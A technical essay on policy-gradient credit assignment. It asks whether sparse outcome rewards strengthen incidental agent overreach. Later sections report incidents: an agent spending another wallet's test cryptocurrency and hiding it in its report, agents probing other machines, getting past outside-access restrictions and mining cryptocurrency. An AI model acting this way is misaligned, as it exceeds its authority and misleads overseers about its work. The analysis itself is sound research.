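# Credit assignment under sparse outcome rewards and the reinforcement of incidental agent actions

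## How agents are trained on final outcomes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. After reading a task, it issues a command, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits a result or runs out of time. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. On long tasks, the grader often scores each attempt only once, at the end.

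Training on final outcomes may reinforce actions that nobody requested and that did not help. For example, an agent fixing a bug may start a second server and never use it, or request write access to an unrelated repository. If the fix works anyway, the algorithm reinforces the whole run, apparently including the server and the access request. Agents might therefore learn to take more access and computing power than they need, and learn this faster as tasks get longer. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm uses the single score to update the model.

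### One score for 200 tool calls

A coding agent might receive a bug report and a copy of the code. It works through tool calls, each a shell command that might search for a function, change a line or run the program. After, say, 200 calls, it submits a patch. Tests that the agent has never seen then run on the patched code, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), which presents a framework for training tool-using agents, uses this set-up for bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, with a shell as the agent's only tool and a binary reward from hidden tests.

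The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next command, given the bug report and every command and output so far. The model's parameters determine these probabilities, and training changes the parameters. A *trajectory* is one complete run, from the first call to the submission, and its *horizon* is the number of actions in it, 200 in this case. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from an agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can complete at a fixed reliability. A job that takes a person four hours might take an agent 50 calls or 2,000.

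A *sparse outcome reward* is a single score given at the end, with none for the steps before it. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward to zero at every step but the last, and uses the final reward of 0 or 1 as the score $R$ of the whole trajectory. Researchers were still working from this setup in autumn 2026. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes the test result of the final patch as the typical reward for software agents on long tasks. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts with the ordinary test-based reward for each of the agent's several attempts at a task, then refines it.

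### From a score to changed probabilities

The algorithm now has to turn $R$ into changes in 200 choices. The standard tool is the *policy gradient*, a rule that changes action probabilities in proportion to the reward that followed. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out a family of such rules under the name REINFORCE. For tasks with one reward at the end of each episode, the update is, in modern notation,

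$$\Delta\theta \;=\; \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them after one trajectory.
- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the change.
- $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is the *baseline*, the reward one would have expected anyway.
- $T$ is the horizon, so the sum has 200 terms, one for each call.
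- $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the logarithm of this probability rises fastest.

For each of the 200 calls, the update computes the parameter change that would make that call more likely in the situation where it occurred. It then adds up the 200 changes and multiplies the total by one number, $R-b$. This pushes the probability of all 200 calls up if $R-b$ is positive and down if it is negative.

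It may look odd that one number should multiply every term, but it follows from the way probabilities combine. Training aims to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy produces. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and of probabilities for the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. With the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, Liu, in *Policy Gradients*, a set of course notes, arrives at

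$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over trajectories. So attaching the whole reward to every step is, on average, a correct recipe for raising expected reward. For any single trajectory it is a noisy one, and Liu notes that the same reward may go to many unrelated earlier actions.

Suppose the agent solves this bug in one run out of eight, so the baseline is $b = 0.125$. A success then counts as $1 - 0.125 = 0.875$ and a failure as $-0.125$. Without the baseline, a failure would count as zero, so a failed run would not make its own actions less likely. Subtracting $b$ does not change the average update as long as $b$ does not depend on the action taken, and a well-chosen $b$ makes individual updates less noisy.

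Suppose that at one point in the run, the agent has a 0.2 probability of opening a certain configuration file. Williams derives the gradient for a two-way choice like this. With respect to the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of opening the file divided by the probability of leaving it closed), the gradient is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ when the agent opens the file. If the agent opens it and the run succeeds, the log-odds rise by $0.875 \times 0.8\,\alpha = 0.7\alpha$. If the agent opens it and the run fails, they fall by $0.1\alpha$. These updates are the same whether or not the file had anything to do with the bug.

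The quantity $R-b$ is an *advantage*: it measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The term also applies to a single action. The advantage of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$A(s,a)=q(s,a)-v(s)$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the expected reward once the agent has taken $a$, and $v(s)$ is the expected reward before it chooses. If opening the file that contains the bug lifts the chance of success from 0.125 to 0.30, that call has an advantage of 0.175. If a mistaken edit lowers the chance from 0.30 to 0.20, its advantage is −0.10. In a successful run that contains both calls, the update above multiplies both by the same 0.875.

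A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action can't affect earlier rewards. When the only reward comes at the end, this changes nothing, because all 200 calls come before it.

### GRPO and the shared score

The baseline requires an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method for language models, gets its estimate from a second network, usually about as large as the policy itself, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). GRPO runs the policy several times on the same task and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. For a group of $G$ trajectories, trajectory $i$ gets the advantage

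$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

There is no $t$ in this formula. Each trajectory has one advantage, and every step in it receives that number.

If the coding agent attempts the same bug eight times and succeeds once, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The successful run gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failed run gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. (Using the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +2.47 and −0.35.) Each of the 200 calls in the successful run therefore gets +2.65, and each of the 1,400 calls in the seven failed runs, if they are equally long, gets −0.38. Successes get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If four of the eight runs had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. When all eight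 runs succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state as a theorem that when only the final output is rewarded, every token in a run receives the same advantage. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. They remark that when a run succeeds through one correct step in the middle, its irrelevant preamble and filler are "reinforced equally". Their experiments use school mathematics, where the model answers in a single turn, but the theorem follows directly from the formula and also applies to tool calls, which are strings of tokens too. *PBSD* (2026) writes out the gradient for an agent that acts over many turns and likewise finds that all tokens in all turns share one advantage.

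Recent papers use versions of GRPO with additional components, such as clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that clipping and the related probability ratios can make some tokens contribute more to the gradient than others, but that these differences do not reflect how much each action contributed to the outcome. The versions also differ in how they adjust for length. The original formula divides each trajectory's sum by its number of tokens, so each token in a long trajectory counts for less, while the formula in *Self-Credit* divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

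### The credit assignment problem

Working out which of the 200 calls deserve credit for the +2.65 is the *credit assignment* problem, which is much older than language models. By 1961 researchers had posed it for game-playing programs. A chess program makes an enormous number of internal decisions during a game, and credit or blame for the win, loss or draw has to be divided among them. Williams reported that the episodic form of his REINFORCE method was especially slow, and found this unsurprising because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

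*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) observes that a wrong tool call early in a run may do no visible damage until many turns later. *TACO* (2026) divides a run into the reasoning before a tool call, the call itself, and the reasoning after it. GRPO reinforces the call whenever the final answer is right, even if the call didn't contribute, and it weakens sound early reasoning whenever a later call makes the answer wrong. Much recent work tries to score steps individually. For example, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by rerunning parts of a task with a different action.

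Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, criticized training on final outcomes in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He described a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets three correct answers. Training then raises the probability of every token in the three successful attempts, including any wrong turns the model may have taken before reaching the answer. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute or more of work yields one number, which the algorithm applies to everything the model did. A person who had solved the problem would look back and sort the useful parts from the rest. Karpathy described the problem as noise, but still thought the method better than the earlier approach of simply imitating people. He also acknowledged that the leading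 laboratories are fairly closed, so outsiders cannot be sure what they do now.

### The hitchhiking argument

Karpathy's complaint is about inefficiency. The hitchhiking argument turns it into a worry about safety, by applying it to two kinds of action. An *incidental action* leaves the chance of reward unchanged in the situation where the agent takes it. *Overreach* is any action outside what the agent was asked or authorized to do, whether or not it helps with the task. The unused server and the needless request for write access can be both at once, and on this argument they ride along with the success of the run:

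1. Outcome training strengthens every action in a successful trajectory, including actions that contributed nothing to the success.
2. Longer trajectories contain more incidental actions, some of which are overreach.
3. The reward does not penalize these actions.
4. Therefore outcome training strengthens overreach, and does so more as the horizon grows.

Because all the actions in a run share one score, a success strengthens every one of them. *DRACO* (2026) explains that in long runs, one advantage multiplies all the tokens, so every decision in the trajectory receives identical credit.

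The published evidence that long runs contain more idle actions is weaker. *SWE-MILE* says that a score on the final patch makes redundant behaviour in successful runs hard to identify, but it gives no count. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains software agents, reports that about 20% of trajectories ran out of their token or turn budget. It attributes the failure to submit mainly to underconfidence, which led the agent into redundant rounds of checking, and to the agent's own tests being too strict. Redundant checking is at least similar to incidental action, but these runs failed to finish, and the argument needs idle actions in runs that succeed. Training can also lengthen runs. *MCP-Universe RL* trained an agent on general tool use, and its average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to over 5,000 while its success rate rose from about 0.48 to 0.55. The paper attributes the growth to useful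 probing of the applications, so the result shows that runs got longer but not how much of them was idle.

*SWE-Master* defines the outcome as 1 if the patch passes both the tests that the bug had broken and the tests that passed before, and 0 otherwise. It applies a separate factor when the run stops at a limit on time, steps or tokens, and another rule keeps infrastructure failures from influencing the training. The formula does not take into account which files the agent opened or what access it obtained, so it carries no penalty for these actions.

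The hitchhiking argument implies that training on longer runs makes an agent more likely to overreach at each opportunity. This is a stronger claim than that agents overreach more often in longer runs. An agent that makes 2,000 calls has, other things being equal, ten times as many opportunities to overreach as one that makes 200, so it would overreach more often per run even if training had not changed its tendencies. Developers could test the stronger claim by training one copy of a model on 20-call tasks and another on 200-call tasks, then putting both in the same situation with the same unneeded permission within reach. If the argument is right, the copy trained on longer tasks should take the permission more often.

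## What makes an action incidental

The hitchhiking argument is about actions that contribute nothing to a success, and testing it requires an exact definition of these actions. An action $a$ is incidental in a situation $s$ if its advantage $A(s,a)$ is zero, that is, if $q(s,a)=v(s)$.

Suppose the coding agent has already fixed the bug and has a 0.90 chance of passing the hidden tests. It then starts a second server that it will never use, and the chance stays at 0.90. Starting the server is incidental, even though nine in ten of the runs that continue from there will earn the reward. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) points out that expected reward ties an action to all the rewards that follow it, whether or not the action caused them. Subtracting $v(s)$, the expected reward before the action, leaves the action's causal effect on expected reward.

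### Zero compared with what

Often the agent's choice is simply whether to do something or not. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, $q_1$ the expected reward if it does, and $q_0$ the expected reward if it doesn't. Then $v(s)=p\,q_1+(1-p)\,q_0$, and so

$$A(s,a)=q_1-v(s)=(1-p)(q_1-q_0)$$

The advantage is correctly zero when $q_1=q_0$, but it also shrinks as the action becomes a habit. An action that raises the chance of success by two percentage points has an advantage of 1.6 points if the agent takes it one time in five, and 0.2 points if the agent takes it nine times in ten. If the agent always takes it, the advantage is zero, however useful the action is, because $v(s)$ already includes its effect. A useful action is not incidental even when its advantage is zero, so for settled habits the right comparison is between $q_1$ and $q_0$.

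With more than two options, $v(s)$ is an average over all of them, weighted by how often the policy picks each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a drone that serves users of a communication network and whose expected reward is 4.2. Moving to a busy area brings 6.8, an advantage of +2.6. Staying put brings 4.0 and moving toward the charging station brings 2.7, so their advantages are −0.2 and −1.5. Staying put earns plenty of reward, but slightly less than the policy's average. A fourth option worth 4.2 would have zero advantage, even though it would be clearly worse than moving to the busy area.

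An action can also have zero advantage and still decide the outcome of a particular run. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) opens with two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but in a fair lottery any other choice had the same expected reward. Similarly, when the coding agent chooses between two files that look equally likely to contain the bug, its choice has zero advantage at that moment, even though opening the right one first may save the run.

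Whether an action is incidental also depends on the agent's current policy, because both $q$ and $v$ depend on what the policy does afterwards. Starting a spare server is incidental for an agent that never uses it, but the same command gains a positive advantage if later training teaches the agent to run its tests there. *Direct Advantage Estimation* includes a proof that later choices affect an action's advantage only until the action stops being relevant to future rewards.

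### Actions that are easy to mistake for incidental ones

Some actions help only in some of the training tasks. Suppose that requesting write access raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points in one task out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. If the task description shows which kind of task it is, the request is useful in the one and incidental in the nine. If the agent can't tell the tasks apart when it chooses, the request raises its chance of success by 3 percentage points on average. The request is then not incidental, even though nine transcripts out of ten would show a permission that the agent never used. A policy that asks for access "just in case" may therefore have learned an action that improves its average success rate.

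Other actions do slight harm. A redundant command uses up a turn, and turns can be scarce. In the *SWE-Master* training runs, about a fifth of trajectories hit a limit on tokens or turns. If one extra command pushes one run in 200 over its limit just before a correct patch, it lowers the success rate by half a percentage point. The reward then penalizes the command even though no rule forbids it. For agents that work close to their limits, this weakens the hitchhiking argument's third premise, that the reward does not penalize these actions.

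An action can also accompany success without causing it. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, the agent's own tests pass near the end of 40 runs, and 36 of those earn the reward. The tests still fail in the other 60, and 6 of those earn it. The agent starts its spare server only when its tests pass, and then half the time. The server seems to raise the success rate from 30% (24 of 80 runs) to 90% (18 of 20). But among the runs where the tests passed, 18 of 20 succeed with the server and 18 of 20 succeed without it, so its advantage is zero.

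*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests learning algorithms on a task with this pattern. The agent takes 100 actions, the first of which selects a "skill" branch or a "luck" branch. On the luck branch, chance determines at the second step whether the run is rewarded, and all actions after the first "have zero causal effect". Half of the runs on this branch are still rewarded, and a method that spread the reward over the whole run would credit every action, including those that had no effect.

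### Authorization is a separate question

Whether an action is overreach depends on what the user or the operator asked for and allowed. Suppose the coding agent reads a colleague's notes and finds a hint about the bug. The agent has overreached if the operator had not permitted this, and otherwise has stayed within its authority. The hint is equally useful in both cases, and as long as the grader scores only the patch, $q$ and $v$ are the same too. Changing the grader can also alter the advantage of reading the notes without affecting whether the agent was permitted to read them.

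Leaving aside actions that lower the chance of reward, this gives four combinations:

| | Authorized | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of reward | Opening the file that contains the bug | Paying a required fee from someone else's account |
| Incidental | Rereading a file that has not changed | Obtaining write access to an unrelated repository and never using it |

The hitchhiking argument is about incidental overreach, which does not raise the chance of reward. When overreach helps an agent earn reward, training strengthens it because it works, and would do so even with perfect credit assignment. So a report that an agent exceeded its authority supports the argument only if the overreach was incidental, and news coverage seldom establishes that.

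### Overreach that paid

In one OpenAI case, an agent's overreach had an obvious use. On June 26, 2026, a research model from the company's GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for cryptocurrency trading. The incident happened during internal training, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes part of the assignment, which was to replace placeholder addresses with working contracts on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Contracts are programs that run on the network, and installing one requires a fee in test currency, which has no value outside testing.

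OpenAI had given the agent no funded wallet and no permission to spend from accounts it might find. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the agent first tried services that hand out free test currency, but got none. It then checked 362 addresses, found an account with enough in it, and paid the fee from that account. In its logged reasoning, the agent considered whether this was ethical and decided it was acceptable on the grounds that the money was abandoned and worthless. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the agent said it had completed the task but did not disclose whose funds it had used, and that OpenAI discovered this only on September 25.

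The agent had to pay the fee to get a contract, and it needed the contract to complete the assignment. If the grader checked for working contracts, the payment therefore had a large positive advantage. It is less clear whether the agent's silence about the money was also useful, because that depends on what else the grader checked. Silence made no difference if the grader looked only at the contracts, but it would have helped if the grader also read the final report and marked down unauthorized spending.

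### Four cases from OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after seeing unwanted behaviour, added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories, and tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier situations. Three of the cases below are among the actions the monitor missed, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity. The fourth comes from an evaluation before the pause. Because advantage refers to a training reward, behaviour seen in use or in an evaluation has to be judged by what the same action would have earned in training.

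In one replay, the agent noticed that a computing resource it had seen earlier was missing. It began exploring its user's other machines and connected to them. It also tried and failed to connect to other OpenAI employees' machines, which OpenAI says it did "without a good reason to do so". This is the best candidate for incidental overreach among the four. But searching for the missing resource might have had a small chance of finding something useful. OpenAI's comment is a judgment about the agent's reasons and isn't based on a measurement of the action's effect.

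The agent also needed a command-line tool for Linear, a program for tracking tasks, and reached it by launching a second session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex with broad permissions. OpenAI notes that the agent could have reached the tool without them. Launching the session probably helped compared with doing nothing, but the extra permissions probably added nothing compared with launching the same session on narrower ones. The command was therefore useful as a whole, but the part that made it overreach was incidental.

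In another replay, search processes had jammed and every shell command hung. The agent tried to kill every process it could on that machine. The command timed out and never took effect, but that does not make it incidental, because advantage depends on the agent's prospects when it chose the action. With the shell frozen, the agent had little chance of finishing. Killing everything might have freed the shell or destroyed the agent's own work, so the advantage could have been positive or negative. It would have been zero only if the two possibilities balanced.

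The public posting occurred during an evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent instead followed the contest's instructions, which call for a submission on the public site GitHub, and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. The submission was useful to the agent's score if a grader checked the contest's instructions, but not if it measured only the training method. The agent may also have carried over a habit from tasks where following every written instruction was rewarded. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, although it does not connect this with the posting.

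### ROME and the mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (December 31, 2025), a paper by an Alibaba team on its open agent model ROME, is widely cited for an agent that mined cryptocurrency during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. The violations came back at irregular intervals over multiple runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the calls that led to it. The team also reports that the agent opened a remote connection to an outside address and diverted graphics processors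 to mining.

The team infers that these acts arose as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. That phrase covers two different possibilities. If the mining was instrumental, it raised the chance of reward and training would have tended to strengthen it, whereas its advantage may have been zero if it was only a side effect. The team also states that the task prompts did not request the acts and that the tasks did not require them. This makes the acts overreach, but an unnecessary action can still raise the chance of reward.

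Mining seems unlikely to have helped ROME with its programming tasks, which came with unit tests that mined coins do not help pass. It might even have done slight harm if it slowed the agent's own work. The mining was therefore probably incidental overreach, though this is inferred from the nature of mining and not from anything the team measured. The paper gives no success rates for episodes with and without mining, and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether outcome rewards strengthened the behaviour or it came from earlier training. Even with better numbers, the case would be an awkward test of the plain shared-score update, because ROME's training algorithm assigns credit to chunks of interaction instead of single tokens.

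Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to get a high score, but the ROME paper offers no evidence for this. The article also acknowledges that the trigger is unclear, and suggests that ROME's training data may have included material on mining.

### Rerunning from the same state

A transcript cannot show whether an action was incidental, because it records only what happened after the action, not how often the agent would have succeeded from the same point without it. The agent's stated reasons do not show this either, since an agent can give a sensible reason for a useless command or find something valuable without planning to.

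The training system's own figures are not much better. *Subjective functions* (2025) points out that agents rarely have direct access to the advantage function and rely on an estimate. A common estimator, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), uses an approximate value function and trades bias against random error. GRPO's shared score does not estimate the advantage of individual actions.

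A direct test is to rerun the task from the moment of choice:

1. Save the complete state just before the action, including files, running processes and the conversation so far.
2. From that copy, run the agent to the end many times with the action forced, keeping the policy fixed.
3. Run it equally often with the action blocked, letting the agent choose among its other options with their usual relative probabilities.
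4. Score every run with the grader used in training, and compare the two success rates.

The difference between the two rates is an estimate of $q_1-q_0$, and multiplying it by $1-p$ gives the advantage. The agent must be free to choose its later steps in the blocked runs, because deleting the command from a finished transcript and leaving the rest unchanged would miss any later step that depended on it.

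Saving the state is often difficult. OpenAI warns in a footnote that its replays may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. Enough reruns will average out the randomness. An imperfect copy is a more serious problem, because the reruns may then measure the action's effect in a situation the agent never faced. For the agent that went looking for a missing resource, a faithful copy would have to include the other machines and their contents.

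The number of reruns depends on the size of the effect. To detect a difference $\delta$ between success rates $q_0$ and $q_1$, the usual approximation for the number of runs in each group is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[q_0(1-q_0)+q_1(1-q_1)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of two percentage points, from 50% to 52%, $n$ is about 9,800 runs per group, or 19,600 in all. If each rerun takes another 100 tool calls, classifying one action in one situation takes nearly two million calls. The test needs fewer runs when success is rare or nearly certain. A rise from 12.5% to 14.5% takes about 4,600 runs per group, and a rise from 90% to 92% takes about 3,200.

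Large effects take few runs to confirm. In the test-currency case, five runs with the payment and five without might be enough. If all five runs with the payment succeeded and all five without it failed, chance alone would produce a split that clean less than 1% of the time.

No number of runs can prove that an effect is exactly zero. With 9,800 runs per group and identical success rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends 1.4 percentage points in either direction. With 200 runs per group, it extends almost 10. So "incidental" has to mean that the effect is smaller than some stated margin, and a margin of 10 points would classify as incidental many actions that are worth reinforcing.

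Researchers could spread the reruns across similar situations, for example with ten reruns per group in each of 1,000 places where an agent could take an unneeded permission. This measures the average effect of taking the permission across those places. The average could be near zero even if the permission helps in some tasks and does harm in others.

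## The average effect of training on an action that does not matter

Suppose reruns have shown that starting the spare server doesn't change the coding agent's chance of success. According to the hitchhiking argument's first premise, outcome training still strengthens the action because it occurs in successful runs. But the agent also starts the server in failed runs, and training on a failed run makes every action in it less likely. In some successful runs the agent doesn't start the server, and training on those runs makes not starting it more likely. The average effect of training is the sum of all these changes.

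### Four kinds of run

Say the agent starts the server 20% of the time and passes the hidden tests in 25% of runs, whether it starts the server or not. With a baseline of 0.25, a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. The gradient for the log-odds of starting the server is $1-0.2=0.8$ when the agent starts it and $-0.2$ when it doesn't. Multiplying the reward term by the gradient, and then by how often each kind of run occurs, gives the average contribution per run (leaving out the learning rate):

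| Kind of run | Share of runs | $R-b$ | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server started, run succeeds | 0.05 | +0.75 | +0.8 | +0.03 |
| Server started, run fails | 0.15 | −0.25 | +0.8 | −0.03 |
| Server not started, run succeeds | 0.20 | +0.75 | −0.2 | −0.03 |
| Server not started, run fails | 0.60 | −0.25 | −0.2 | +0.03 |

The contributions sum to zero. The hitchhiking argument describes the runs in the top row, each of which raises the log-odds by 0.6, the largest change from any kind of run. These runs are also the rarest. A failure with the server lowers the log-odds by only 0.2 but happens three times as often, so the two contributions cancel.

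The same arithmetic applies to the example Karpathy gave Patel, in which a model solves a mathematics problem in three attempts out of a hundred. Suppose 20% of attempts contain a wrong turn that does not affect the answer. On average, 0.6 of the three successes and 19.4 of the 97 failures contain it. Each success counts as +0.97 and each failure as −0.03, so the upward total is $0.6\times0.97=0.582$ and the downward total is $19.4\times0.03=0.582$. Rare successes get a large weight, but there are enough failures to offset them.

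The average effect is also zero without a baseline, when a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so failures contribute nothing. Successes with the server contribute $0.05\times0.8=+0.04$, and successes without it contribute $0.20\times(-0.2)=-0.04$. The two cancel because making one option more likely makes the other less likely.

Some training methods discard the failures and train the model to imitate its own successes. These methods never directly penalize a run, but they still do not change how often the model starts the server, because it does so in 20% of its successes and 20% of all its runs.

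Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, turn this comparison into a measure of how much an action contributes to an outcome:

$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{p(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1$$

The numerator is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, given that it later reached outcome $u$. The denominator is the policy's ordinary probability of taking $a$ in $s$. For the server and the outcome "success", the measure is $0.20/0.20-1=0$.

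The measure depends heavily on the choice of outcome $u$. If $u$ is the exact final state of the machine, with the spare server still running, then the agent certainly started the server, and the measure is $1/0.20-1=4$. Meulemans and colleagues warn that in environments where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, all earlier actions appear to contribute to it. The hitchhiking argument can seem convincing for a similar reason, since every call in a successful transcript was necessary for that particular path. But the reward depends only on whether the patch passes.

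### The proof

The result does not depend on the numbers. Consider the part of the update that comes from the agent's choice in an arbitrary situation $s$.

1. The average reward after action $a$ is $q(s,a)$, so the average update from this choice is

$$g(s)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big[q(s,a)-b\big]$$

2. If the reward does not depend on the choice, every option has the same expected reward, $q(s,a)=v(s)$. The bracket is then a constant and can move outside the sum.

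3. By the identity $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$, what remains inside the sum is the gradient of each probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, and 1 does not change with the parameters:

$$g(s)=\big[v(s)-b\big]\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\big[v(s)-b\big]\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of an online course, calls the last step the expected grad-log-prob lemma. The lemma also implies that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

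Training has no average effect on an action that does not matter, even when the baseline is far from the agent's success rate at the point where it acts. The hypothetical agent starts its server only after its own tests pass. From that point it succeeds 90% of the time whether or not it starts the server, while its success rate over all runs is 42%. With 0.42 as the baseline, runs in which it starts the server get an average score of +0.48. Runs in which it reaches the same point and doesn't start the server also average +0.48, so the updates from the two groups cancel on average.

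GRPO also passes the test, at least in its plain form, because its advantage depends only on the rewards in the group. If the reward is 0 or 1 and is equally likely to be 1 whichever option the agent takes, then the distribution of the advantage is also the same for every option. Its average can therefore move outside the sum, as the bracket did. This holds for a group of any size.

### Why one score for 200 calls is enough on average

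The proof treats one choice at a time, while the algorithm multiplies all 200 calls by the same number, which reflects everything that happened in the run. Pang and Wang (2026) show in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* how each choice still receives its own credit. They track the agent's chance of success after each step and observe that the changes add up to the reward minus the initial chance of success.

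For example, the coding agent begins with a 0.125 chance of success. Opening the right file raises it to 0.30, a mistaken edit lowers it to 0.20, and a correct fix raises it to 0.90. The spare server leaves it at 0.90. Passing the hidden tests then raises it to 1. The changes are +0.175, −0.10, +0.70, 0 and +0.10, which add up to 0.875, the score the update attaches to every call.

The server call gets a score of 0.875, which comes entirely from other steps' changes. The earlier changes total +0.775 and were fixed before the agent chose. They make starting the server more likely when the agent starts it and less likely when it doesn't, and these effects cancel on average. The later change is +0.10 with probability 0.9 and −0.90 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero whichever option the agent chose. A lasting effect could come only from the server call's own change, which is zero.

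Pang and Wang prove that, for large groups, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as one that gives every step its exact advantage. The two differ by a factor of $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward on that task. The factor is about 3 when the agent succeeds one time in eight, and 2 when it succeeds half the time. Their proof assumes that each action determines the next state, which is true of a model writing text but not of an agent whose commands can have unpredictable results. The conclusion carries over to such agents because the changes caused by unpredictable results also average to zero.

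Perfect credit assignment would thus make individual updates far less noisy without changing the average update. Training reinforces every action in a single successful trajectory, but it does not reinforce every action on average over trajectories. This also removes the simplest reason to expect the effect to grow with the horizon. A run of 2,000 calls may contain ten times as many idle calls as a run of 200, but if the average push on each idle call is zero, the average total push is also zero.

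### Small costs and small benefits

Few actions make exactly no difference. For a choice between doing something and not doing it, with probability $p$ of doing it, the four kinds of run combine into

$$\text{average change in log-odds per run}=\alpha\,p(1-p)(q_1-q_0)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are again the success rates with and without the action. The baseline has dropped out. If starting the server ties up memory and lowers the success rate from 25% to 20%, an agent that starts it 20% of the time gets an average push of $0.2\times0.8\times(-0.05)=-0.008$ per run, times the learning rate. Imitating successes has a similar effect. Only 16.7% of successful runs now contain the server, so a model that imitates them starts it less often.

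The average push of −0.008 is small compared with a single lucky run, which can raise the log-odds by about 0.6, but it always points the same way. With a learning rate of 0.01 on the log-odds, chosen only for illustration, the average push would take about 13,500 runs to reduce the share of runs that start the server from 20% to 10%, and another 23,000 to reduce it to 5%. Suppression slows as the action becomes rare, because fewer runs contain it. The redundant command that makes one run in 200 hit its turn limit lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point, so the first halving would take about 135,000 runs.

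The factor $p(1-p)$ also weakens the push on settled habits. An agent that takes an action 99% of the time rarely produces a run without it for comparison. If the action lowers the success rate by five percentage points, the average push against it is only −0.0005 per run. Training can therefore leave a wasteful habit from an earlier stage almost unchanged, even if it never rewards that habit.

The same formula applies to useful actions. If the agent makes the "just in case" request for write access in 20% of runs, and the request raises the success rate by 3 percentage points on average, the average push toward making the request is $0.16\times0.03=+0.0048$ per run, whether or not the operator permits such requests.

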